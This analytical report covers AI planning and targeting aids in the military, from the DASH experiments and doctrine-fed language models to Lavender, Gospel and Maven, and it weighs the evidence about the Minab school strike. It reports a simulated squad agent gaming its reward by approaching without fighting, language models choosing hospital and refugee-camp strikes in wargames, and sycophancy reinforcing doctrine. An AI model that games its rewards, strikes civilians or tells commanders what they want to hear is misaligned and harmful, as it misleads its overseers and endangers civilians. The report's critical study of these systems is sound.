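The Air Force has not named the people who graded the plans in DASH 3, said whether they knew which plans came from software, or published their criteria. The Department of War says that the 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, collected data on performance and workload in DASH 2, and DefenseScoop says that the host squadron analysed the results of each event. Neither says who decided whether a plan was tactically valid. *DAF Issues RFP for Human-Machine Teaming Decision Advantage Sprint* (Jamison, 2025) reports that the Air Force promised, in its call for proposals for DASH 2, to evaluate the software's effect on the team's decisions. In May 2026 the operators served as "expert evaluators", but they were also helping to improve the tools. The laboratory's assessment software in July measured how crews carried out the process,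 not the quality of the resulting plan.

It is also unclear whether doctrine or TTPs were part of the standard. The 97 per cent would mean something different in each of these cases:

| If a valid plan was one that | A score of 97 per cent would show that the tool |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the 20-page briefing | Used the supplied facts and intent correctly |
| Experienced officers found acceptable | Wrote plans that looked reasonable to those officers |
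| Succeeded in a simulation | Could beat the simulated enemy |
| Followed doctrine and TTPs | Stayed within written guidance |

Graders may well have mixed these, since experienced officers know a good deal of doctrine from memory. But without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell why 52 per cent of the human plans failed. People may have forgotten a missile's range, run out of time, or followed their own service's methods in a problem that called for another's. It is also unclear how graders treated any unorthodox plan that would have worked. If they marked it invalid for departing from TTPs, they penalised the kind of idea that might show the TTPs to be out of date. If they accepted it, a tool could have scored 97 per cent while often contradicting the guidance its users had trained on.

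More has been published about the judges in an older experiment with CADET, an Army planning aid. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans for five scenarios taken from Army exercises. The experimenters gave the software's plans the same visual style as the staff's so that appearance would not affect the grades. Both sets of plans received about the same grades, although the software's took around 20 minutes and the staff's about 16 person-hours. The Air Force could have a similar panel score DASH plans separately on whether they would work and whether they followed current guidance. Doctrine writers could then focus on the plans that scored well on the first measure but badly on the second.

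### Checking 6,000 options an hour

General Claude expects people to keep checking machine-generated plans "for the foreseeable future". At 6,000 options an hour, a person who checked them all would have 0.6 seconds for each. If the options were spread evenly over 20 problems, the person would have three minutes to check the 300 options for each problem. If 70 per cent were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be unsound. The 70 per cent figure comes from one company's tool and is used here only for illustration.

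The crew needs only one good plan, so nobody has to check all 300. If a check takes 30 seconds, an operator who picks options at random and stops at the first sound one will need 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, checks on average, which takes about 43 seconds. The number of options is then less of a problem than it first appears.

People miss subtle errors. Suppose 70 per cent of the options are sound, and the operator catches two-thirds of the unsound ones and never rejects a sound one. Out of every 100 options, the operator would accept 70 sound ones and 10 unsound ones, so one accepted plan in eight would be bad. At 20 problems an hour, that is two or three bad plans an hour. If 97 per cent of the options were sound, the same operator would accept about one bad plan in 98, or roughly one every five hours. Better software can therefore greatly reduce the number of bad plans, as can an operator who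 knows what to look for.

Operators often lacked that knowledge in DASH. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the software brought up space, naval and cyber options that a battle manager might not have considered, but also admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. Operators are therefore least able to check the recommendations that add most to what they already know. Reasons beside each option can help if they list what the software considered, since an operator who sees no entry for weather might then check the weather.

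Filtering removes unsound options before anyone sees them. If a filter caught 80 of the 90 unsound options and removed no sound ones, 220 options would remain, and fewer than 5 per cent of them would be unsound. Filters suit limits that someone can state exactly, such as fuel, range or a zone closed by the ROE. They cannot account for a factor that is missing from the data, so a filter without weather information would have passed every infrared weapon in DASH 2. Doctrine is a poor basis for a filter because commanders may depart from it when they have reasons. It would be better for the software to mark options that depart from doctrine and leave them on the list.

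Ranking also shortens the work, by putting the most promising options first. In DASH 2 the software ranked its recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. The operator then depends on how many of the top few options are valid, and the overall rate of 70 per cent is a poor guide to that. Depending on the quality of the ranking, the first ten could be nearly all sound or nearly all unsound. In a hypothetical case, an infrared weapon has a 0.9 chance of a kill in clear air and 0.2 in cloud, while a radar-guided one has 0.8 in both. Software without data on the cloud will rank every infrared option above every radar-guided one. The first ten options an operator checks will then all contain the same mistake, and the operator may be reassured because they agree.

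Grouping similar plans would help with this, because the operator could reject all the infrared options at once and move on to a different kind of attack. But *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), a study of planning software for ground combat, lists how best to group results for a decision-maker as an open research question.

Filtering and ranking also move part of the decision from the operator to the software. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes a person "in the loop", who helps to build the decision, from a person "on the loop", who makes the final choice after the computer has made and ranked the recommendations. Zall expects the software to work "behind the glass", mostly unnoticed by the operator. An option that a filter has removed is then as hard to question as a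 radar track that Aegis has dropped from the display. Reviewers could still sample the removed and low-ranked options after each exercise, when they have more than three minutes, to look for good plans that the operators never saw.

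## Language models that plan from doctrine

Developers can give a language model written doctrine, much as the software in the third DASH experiment worked from a written briefing. A language model is trained on text to generate new text one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before. The training text probably included some published manuals, but the model may reproduce them inaccurately or mix up editions, so developers who want plans that follow doctrine have to supply the doctrine themselves.

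### Getting doctrine into a model

The simplest method is to paste passages of doctrine into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts writing. Anyone can then see which passages the model had. Current models accept prompts hundreds of pages long, but someone still has to choose the pages. According to *IFPV* (2026), a proposal for generating plans and testing them in simulation, a model given a long prompt with many constraints may write conflicting actions, commit more resources than the force has or order physically impossible movements.

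Retrieval automates the choice of passages:

1. Software cuts a library of manuals into short passages.
2. A second model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages about similar subjects get similar numbers.
3. The software turns the planner's question into an embedding too, and finds the passages closest to it.
4. It adds those passages to the prompt, and the language model writes a plan that can cite them.

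Staff can update the guidance by replacing a file. But closeness between embeddings mostly reflects subject matter, so a passage can rank first in the search even if it is out of date or applies to a different kind of unit.

Further training changes the model itself. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) describes how a US Army research centre retrained openly available models because general ones handled Army jargon poorly. *SALUTE* (2026), from two South Korean universities, describes further training on doctrine, on sample instructions drawn from doctrine and a decade of defence news, and on preferred answers. A model trained this way does not need a document library, but deleting a file will not remove an old manual's content from it.

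Training can also penalise departures from doctrine. Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026), in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, propose a penalty that grows as a plan's embedding moves away from the embeddings of key doctrinal principles. But two texts can share a subject and have opposite meanings. "Keep a reserve" and "do not keep a reserve" would probably have similar embeddings, so a plan could break the principle and receive only a small penalty.

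A separate program can also check the finished plan against rules. Judson et al. (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, describe a civilian version. A language model extracts rules from a text, and a solver (a program that tests logical statements) applies them. They warn that the extraction depends heavily on the prompt's wording. If the model drops an exception such as "unless the commander approves", the solver will enforce a rule that the manual does not contain.

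Tests of these models mostly measure knowledge of the guidance. The Army centre built its test from doctrine, and *ARMOR 2025* (2026) draws questions from the law of war, rules of engagement and a US ethics regulation. A model could answer such questions well and still write a plan that breaks the rules. *ARMOR 2025* also ties each question to one primary source, so it does not test what a model does when two sources disagree.

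### COA-GPT in a computer game

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army's research laboratory used the simplest method, putting doctrine into the prompt of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The doctrine was three short passages that listed six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. The passages mostly named options, and the nearest thing to a rule was that commanders use the forms of manoeuvre to orient on the enemy and not on terrain.

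The test used the strategy game StarCraft II, which the Army had modified so that the game's units represented tanks, infantry and aircraft. A force of 16 units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. Most of the enemy defended fixed positions at the crossings. A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or driven back across.

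Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with earlier programs trained by reinforcement learning and with a human expert who played 15 times. Each version of COA-GPT wrote five plans, and the game ran each plan ten times. Even without human help, the text-only version scored higher on average than all the earlier programs. With human feedback, the best version came within 3.4 per cent of the expert's average. COA-GPT wrote plans in seconds, whereas the best earlier program had trained through 112,000 simulated battles.

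COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other programs. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the others could adjust throughout the battle.

The 50 runs for each version are weaker evidence than they look, because the game is mostly deterministic and there were only five different plans. The human feedback also contained tactical advice, such as sending both friendly aviation units against the enemy's. More importantly for doctrine, every version included the three passages, so the results can't show whether the passages helped. Nobody graded the plans against the passages either. The prompt asked the model to explain why each plan was feasible and acceptable, but that explanation is only the model's own argument for the plan.

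*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) also criticises the scoring system, using COA-GPT as a case study and warning against planning by numbers, as the United States did with the body count in Vietnam. According to Gallitelli, only 2 per cent of American commanders in a later survey thought that the body count had measured success well. In COA-GPT's game, trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit does not lower the score, though few commanders would consider that trade harmless.

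### AGAMOTTO and a planner on paper

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a newer US Army prototype of the same name for leaders of small units. Its plan generator uses reinforcement learning rather than a language model. The only doctrine it includes is one tactical task, "attack to destroy", which Corbett translated into rewards.

In the test, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of the same size in a simulated village. Training ran on a $4,000 to $5,000 desktop computer, the sort a unit might have in the field, and had to finish within six hours. Corbett compared five variants of the training. All five finished in under four hours, but none reached the ratio of enemy kills to friendly survival required for success. Three recorded no kills and no losses.

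Those three still scored well, averaging between 7.75 and 8.66 points. Corbett's explanation is that training settled too early on a mediocre solution. The reward values suggest that this solution was to advance without ever fighting. The squad earned 0.002 points each time it moved closer to the enemy, which could add up to 10 points over a 5,000-step episode if it made one decision per step. Killing all ten enemy soldiers was worth 9.5 points. With no kills, the score must have come almost entirely from approaching. The only variant that killed anyone was the one from which Corbett had removed the squads' kill and loss rewards.

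Even a doctrinal task as plain as "destroy the enemy" can therefore lose its meaning when it is turned into a reward. The simulator also left out much of what TTPs cover at this level, including scouting ahead and taking cover in buildings. Corbett now proposes to start training from the leader's own plan and improve on it. Nobody has tested this yet, but it would probably keep the output closer to the methods the leader was taught.

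*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, April 2026) describes a much broader design, with no experiment to support it. Doctrine sets the order of work, from mission analysis through developing and war-gaming courses of action to choosing one, and different software handles different steps. Park and colleagues argue that this lets a commander trace how the system reached its recommendation, which is harder when a single model does everything.

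The design also uses the enemy's doctrine. A model trained on it would estimate where unseen enemy units are, for example by placing artillery behind high ground. The map would show observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. The distinction is sensible, but the later steps rely on the whole map, and the estimates would be wrong if the enemy ignored its own manuals.

### A plan with citations

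Retrieval lets a planner show its sources, which can make a bad step look well supported. Suppose a language model with a library of manuals writes this order (the manuals are invented too):

> 1. Bravo Company crosses the river at the northern ford at 0500 and seizes the bridge from the far side.
> 2. Vehicles keep 50 metres apart at the ford. (*River Crossings*, 2012)
> 3. Mortars lay smoke on the far bank until the first platoon is across. (*Mortar Fires*, 2024)
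> 4. The company masses combat power at the decisive point. (*Operations*, 2025)
> 5. The reserve platoon crosses as soon as the first platoon reaches the far bank. (*The Attack*, 2023)

The spacing in line 2 comes from a superseded manual. The current edition of *River Crossings* requires 150 metres, because drones have made bunched vehicles easy targets. The two passages are identical except for that number, so their embeddings are nearly the same and the search could return either. Real collections mix editions too. Park and colleagues cite two US Army manuals with the same title, one from 1994 and one from 2019. Labelling each manual as current or superseded and searching only the current ones solves the problem, as long as someone keeps the labels up to date.

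Line 3 follows a current manual but conflicts with another. *Mortar Fires* recommends smoke to hide a crossing, while *Small Drones* tells units to keep the far bank clear so that their own drones can watch it. If the search returns only the mortar passage, the order will not show the disagreement. If it returns both, the model may follow one and not mention the other. A single prompt can also contradict itself, as COA-GPT's did when it allowed two commands and then gave an example plan that used a third. Where both manuals are doctrine, the software should show the two passages together, because the choice belongs to the commander.

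Nobody can test line 4, because almost any plan could be said to mass combat power somewhere. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a checker that uses ordinary code to test precise instructions and a language model to answer yes or no for the rest. Code could check the vehicle spacing, but the language model would have to judge massing. A commander who sees a tick beside line 4 may not realize that it is only the model's opinion.

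The citation in line 5 is real and is about reserves, but it does not support the step. *The Attack* tells the commander to keep a reserve and decide when to use it, whereas the order uses the reserve automatically when the first platoon arrives. A hurried reader who looks up the passage will see that it is about reserves and probably not check further.

These failures follow from how retrieval works, and they are not listed by how common they are. The closest evidence comes from a US Army brigade's exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, which three of its staff officers described for the Modern War Institute. A planner talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the correct doctrinal format. During the exercise, the staff found wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that mark stages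 of an advance) and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. Some drafts contained plausible names for control measures that did not exist in the original order. Section chiefs caught these errors because they checked everything.

Checking an order this way takes 100 minutes if it has 200 cited steps and each takes 30 seconds to compare with its source. The brigade spent about 23 hours on each order, so it had time for this, but an Air Force crew with ten minutes for a tasking would not.

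### Red lines without the rules

ROE and the law of war leave much less room for judgement than doctrine does. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how often language models would choose to attack civilians in a simulated air war. Each simulation had six fictional nations, all played by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. Each turn, every nation could choose up to three of 30 actions. Five were strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as ports and power stations, and five on plainly civilian ones, including a hospital and a refugee camp. The other 15 ranged from peace talks to sanctions.

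Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 for each model, split evenly between settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 3.47 | 66.7% | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.50 | About a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 0.90 | 16.7% | 14.77 |

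Only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini in the number of civilian strikes is statistically clear. But a clearly smaller share of GPT-4o's simulations than LLaMA's contained any such strike.

Each simulation allowed up to 252 choices (six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns), so even LLaMA's 3.47 strikes were little more than 1 per cent of the maximum. But the strikes became more common as the war went on. At least one nation chose a civilian target in 2.5 per cent of the first four turns and in 25.3 per cent of the last five, so a short test would have missed most of these strikes.

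Drinkall also assigned an expected number of deaths to every dual-use and civilian strike. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The idea comes from US rules of engagement, which have required senior leaders to approve strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians (30 in Iraq in 2003). Drinkall's values come from the three deadliest recorded attacks of each type, so they are useful mainly for comparing models. The paper also inconsistently values a strike on a refugee camp at 86 deaths in one place and 64 in another.

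Drinkall acknowledges that the design may have encouraged violence, because half the menu options were strikes. There were no human players for comparison. The published prompts contain no legal text, ROE or doctrine, so the benchmark measures only the models' default behavior and can't show how they would act if given those rules. All three models are well behind those of late 2026.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945, with legal dilemmas such as human shields built in. The leading commercial models mostly stayed within the law, while small models meant for battlefield hardware broke it in up to nearly 70 per cent of cases. Having the models write out their reasoning first reduced violations considerably. *WARBENCH* scores separately whether a model names the legal constraint and whether its plan obeys it.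 Tests of doctrine could do the same, because a plan can quote a rule and then break it. The small models' results are a problem for units that need a planner to work offline, since these are the models they could most easily run.

### When the model follows doctrine too well

So far the danger has been a plan that departs from guidance without anyone noticing. Srivatsan (2026), in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, worries about the reverse. Srivatsan, a retired Indian Navy commander, argues that AI can entrench doctrine through a loop with five stages:

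1. Planners build assumptions into the system, such as that an adversary will act rationally.
2. Historical training data reflects the same assumptions, so the system seems to confirm them.
3. The system does generate unusual scenarios, but it gives them low confidence scores and they end up in annexes.
4. Commanders under pressure accept whatever matches doctrine, since only departures need a justification.
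5. The system ranks its output by confidence and relevance, so commanders never see the unusual scenarios and nobody notices that the options have narrowed.

Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, reinforces the loop. On this account, the problem lies in how ideas are ranked, so a more inventive model's best ideas would still end up in the annex.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a hypothetical example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a goal that worked in training leads to poor choices elsewhere. In their example, a system rewarded for decisions that are "coherent with existing doctrine" may do badly against an opponent who uses irregular tactics, because such tactics are hard to anticipate in training data.

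Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Against a conventional enemy, a doctrinal plan succeeds 70 per cent of the time and an unorthodox one 50 per cent. Against irregulars, the figures are 40 and 65 per cent. If success is worth 1 point and developers add a bonus of 0.3 for following doctrine, the doctrinal plan scores 0.70 against irregulars and the unorthodox one 0.65. Even after training against irregulars, the system will recommend the worse plan unless the developers cut the bonus below 0.25. The danger here is setting the bonus too high, whereas the dogfighting penalty risked being too low.

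Srivatsan relies mainly on the 2026 war with Iran, writing that AI tools produced scenarios in which Iran attacked the Gulf's economy, but marked them "low confidence" and left them in annexes. If true, this would strongly support the third stage of the loop. But the only source Srivatsan cites for it is a Cato Institute commentary on the war, and Srivatsan cites no planning documents, so the claim is best treated as conjecture.

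The Iranian examples also conflate doctrine with forecasting. An expectation that Iran would rely on proxies, because it had done so from 2015 to 2024, is a forecast based on past behaviour. A planner could get that forecast right or wrong whether or not they followed the manuals. Park and colleagues' design would link doctrine and forecasting, since it predicts enemy positions from enemy doctrine and trains its war-gaming model partly on doctrinal principles. That makes Srivatsan's loop a realistic risk for such a system, but nobody has yet built and tested the system.

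Exercises with real staffs give some support to the claim that people defer to the machine. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a US Army War College game in July 2025 in which a tool based on GPT-4o gave a team a plan that ignored resource limits. The players noticed after 30 minutes, and one of them still objected, "The machine said it was okay." This is an example of automation bias in one team, but it is little evidence about doctrine, because the plan's fault was that it exceeded resource limits, not that it followed doctrine too closely.

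In another exercise that month, students wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack without mentioning Taiwan, and the tool did not mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. One omission is weak evidence for that, particularly since the students missed Taiwan too and nothing they gave the tool mentioned it. They also call their own evidence anecdotal. The omission does fit a weaker version of Srivatsan's worry, that the machine has the same blind spots as its users and so fails to correct them.

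Other staffs used AI to widen their thinking. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, report on four exercises at the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College. Students used a language model most in the early stage of planning, when the aim is to produce many ideas, and when they had to work outside their specialty. Those working within their specialty often found its answers redundant. These findings come from usage records and surveys, which show when students used the model but not whether their plans became more varied. At Fort Polk, the staff kept AI out of developing courses of action, but an officer had it write awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the fire support if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

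Srivatsan similarly recommends instructing the system to argue against the commander's preferred plan. Srivatsan would also run several models built on different assumptions and treat disagreement between them as a reason for human review. The assumptions must differ because models trained on the same manuals may share an error and so agree wrongly, just as several Patriot radars could report the same ghost track.

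Existing tools could test both arguments. Researchers could repeat the COA-GPT experiment with and without doctrine in the prompt, against an enemy that follows doctrine and an irregular enemy that does not. If including doctrine lowered the success rate only against the irregular enemy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways' concern would have its first direct support. To test Srivatsan's argument, they could ask for 20 ranked plans instead of one and play them all. If Srivatsan is right about the loop, the plans that beat the irregular enemy would be on the list, but near the bottom.

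## Targeting systems in Gaza and in the 2026 war with Iran

Software helped people choose real targets in Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran from February 2026, rather than the simulated ones in games and exercises, and it did so much faster than analysts could have by hand. Both armed forces already had procedures for checking a target before a strike, and more is publicly known about what happened to those checks than about the software.

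### From nomination to approval

Armed forces differ in the details, but a planned strike ordinarily goes through five steps:

1. *Nomination.* An analyst proposes a person, building or piece of equipment as a target and gathers the intelligence on it.
2. *Verification.* Other analysts check that the intelligence is accurate and current.
3. *Collateral damage estimate.* Specialists work out how many civilians a given weapon would probably harm, from its blast, the type of building and who is likely to be there at that hour.
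4. *Legal and policy review.* A lawyer advises whether the attack would be lawful. In British doctrine, as Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains, a policy adviser then answers a separate question, "should we?"
5. *Approval.* A commander decides. The more civilians the estimate puts at risk, the more senior that commander usually has to be.

US joint doctrine divides verification into vetting, which checks the intelligence, and validation, which checks whether an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement and still serve the commander's aims. Planners also compare targets with a no-strike list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Targets found during a battle go through the same steps in much less time.

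The steps themselves are written guidance, whereas the limits on civilian harm work like ROE.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that armed forces can use these systems at every step of targeting. The most obvious step is nomination, where mistakes are hard to remove later. If an analyst or a program labels a school as a barracks, the damage estimate will count soldiers instead of pupils, and the lawyer will consider whether a barracks is a lawful target. Only verification is likely to catch the mistake, and only if the checker looks at something other than the record the label was based on.

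### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military said in 2023 that the system automatically extracts current intelligence and gives an analyst a recommendation, which is meant to match the analyst's own identification. Aviv Kochavi, who headed the military during the 2021 war in Gaza, later said that the machine had produced 100 new targets a day in that war, compared with the 50 or so a year that analysts had once found.

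Most public knowledge of Lavender, a system that rates people, comes from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'*, published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people with similar features, such as sharing a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and officers decided how high a score made someone a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets had about 37,000 names.

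According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of them. The army then approved sweeping use of the system. If the sample was 300, the true error rate was probably between 7 and 13 per cent. The definition of a correct result was a bigger weakness than the sample size. Staff counted Lavender as right if the person was affiliated with Hamas, and one source said that the training data had included civil defence workers.

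The error rate also depends on the cut-off, which the officers said kept changing. Suppose 10,000 people score above 80 and 5 per cent of them are not militants. Lowering the cut-off to 60 adds another 10,000 people, of whom 30 per cent are not militants. Now 17.5 per cent of the people on the list are not militants, even though the software has not changed. A test using the cut-off of 80 would not have revealed this higher rate. Even at a steady error rate of 10 per cent, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 who did not belong on it.

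One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks, so a female target meant a mistake. But the mistakes that Abraham's sources described included targeting police officers, men who shared a militant's name and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. The check would have missed most of these.

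Software also took over part of the damage estimate. According to Abraham, it started from the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. A house with ten pre-war residents in a half-empty district would count as five people, even if fifteen displaced relatives had moved in. Another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, where such an estimate matters most.

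The limits on civilian harm rose at the same time. Abraham's sources said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. Before the war, they said, it had allowed none for a junior militant. The New York Times described a similar change in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024). It reported that an order on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier wars with Hamas the limit had often been zero, sometimes five, and only rarely ten or more.

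### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military rejects much of this. It told +972 that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that its information systems are tools for analysts. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people whom its forces may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets both the legal definition and the military's own additional restrictions. It said they must also assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm individually for each target, and that a strike is forbidden if the harm would be excessive. The military denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October,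 but maintained that its forces had followed the law throughout.

Some of this is compatible with what Abraham's sources said. A database can rank people by their links to militants without being a list of approved targets, and officers can still treat it as one. The two sides disagree about the independent examination, where the military describes what its directives required and the officers describe what they and their colleagues did.

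Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the dispute, such as the directives themselves or logs of how long each review took. The six unnamed officers are a small group and may not have seen every later check by lawyers or the air force. The military has an obvious interest in the answer. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that people without privileged access can rarely establish what part such a system played in a particular attack.

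### Broken procedure or changed procedure

If the directives were in force as the military describes them, an officer who approved a name after 20 seconds broke them. But Abraham's sources said the army had authorised officers to adopt Lavender's list without examining the raw intelligence behind it. If so, the officers were following their commanders' procedure, whatever the written directives required.

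The evidence on the limits for expected civilian deaths is better. Two separate investigations reported a steep rise, and the military accepts that the rules changed. An officer who approved a strike with an estimate of 15 civilian deaths was within the new limit, and so was following the procedure as commanders had changed it.

It is less clear whether they changed it to fit the volume of output. The order raising the limit came on the first day of the war, about two weeks before the army approved sweeping use of Lavender, so it was probably not a response to the number of targets Lavender produced. The New York Times reported that the military used up much of its pre-war stock of vetted targets within days, and Abraham's sources recalled constant pressure to find more. The demand for targets seems to have come first; software then met it, and 20-second reviews prevented a backlog. Commanders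 could have asked for fewer targets or raised Lavender's cut-off, so it is misleading to describe reviewers as overwhelmed by a machine that nobody could slow down.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. American targeting staff used the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. Its forerunner, Project Maven, began in 2017 as an attempt to spot objects in drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons for them. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, testified in *Written Statement for the Record* that the system had more than 50,000 users.

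At least two language models had some part in the campaign. Summers writes that Maven ran Anthropic's Claude and helped to generate and prioritise targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to deliver "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Contributing to a workflow could mean summarising reports or proposing what to bomb. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said only that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". None of these accounts shows what either model wrote about any particular target.

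The volume of strikes is better documented. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Just Security describes the first day's total as ten times what US staff could have processed before Maven.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds across the whole force, whereas the 20-second figure for Gaza is the time spent on each target. If 50 teams had shared the work, each could have spent 72 minutes on every target it handled, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before. The time actually spent on each target is not public.

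Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and in the same statement said that the time needed to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. These figures presumably refer to different stages, but Stanley did not say which. Reviewers may have more time to study imagery if software collects it in seconds, but they had hardly any time to check it if those seconds include verification.

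US doctrine still required vetting, validation, a check against the no-strike list, a damage estimate and legal review, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon changed those requirements for the campaign. However, Just Security reports that the Trump administration had significantly cut resources for civilian harm assessments and after-action reviews.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and later accounts give 170 or more. Most of the dead were schoolchildren. By 11 March, a preliminary US assessment had found American forces at fault, and the military had opened a formal investigation.

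The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off, painted in bright colours and given playgrounds. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a legitimate military target, according to a legal analysis in Just Security. Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list.

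Reporting that summer suggested that Americans could have known before the strike that the site was a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, describes a missed note identifying it as one. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials had ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports the sources' view that ignoring the warnings contributed directly to the strike.

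None of this comes from a published official finding. Investigators reportedly submitted their work in April, but lawmakers quoted in a CNN report (carried by Egypt Independent, 2026) said in July that Congress still had not received it. Lawmakers demanded its release again on 13 July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Earlier that month, the Associated Press (2026) noted that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although an unnamed US official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

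### What is known about AI's part in it

People blamed AI for the Minab school strike within days. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* then reported that former military officials said this was wrong. But AI could have contributed in several ways, and the evidence differs for each.

| Possible contribution | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| AI mistook the school for a military site | Against it. The label came from an intelligence record dating from when the building was part of the base |
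| AI moved the site up the list or matched a weapon to it | Unknown. Maven did both jobs in this campaign, but nobody has published its output for this target |
| Software failed to warn that the record was old | Against it, if CNN's three sources are right |
| The pace that AI made possible discouraged re-checking | Plausible. "Expediency" fits, but the sources did not tie it to AI |

Stale data is the best-supported explanation for why the school was on the list. According to Military Times, people had curated the data and then fed it to Maven. But stale data doesn't fully explain the strike. If the warnings appeared as reported, the people responsible knew that the record was old and went ahead without checking it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. CNN's later account strengthens that argument,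 because it is hard to argue that a check was unfeasible when the software had prompted users to make one.

It would also make Minab an odd case among the conflicts described so far, because the software prompted people to verify the target, as doctrine required, and they overrode both. The prompt need not have involved AI, since one hand-written rule can compare a record's date with a cut-off. As on USS Vincennes, correct information was available but did not prevent the launch.

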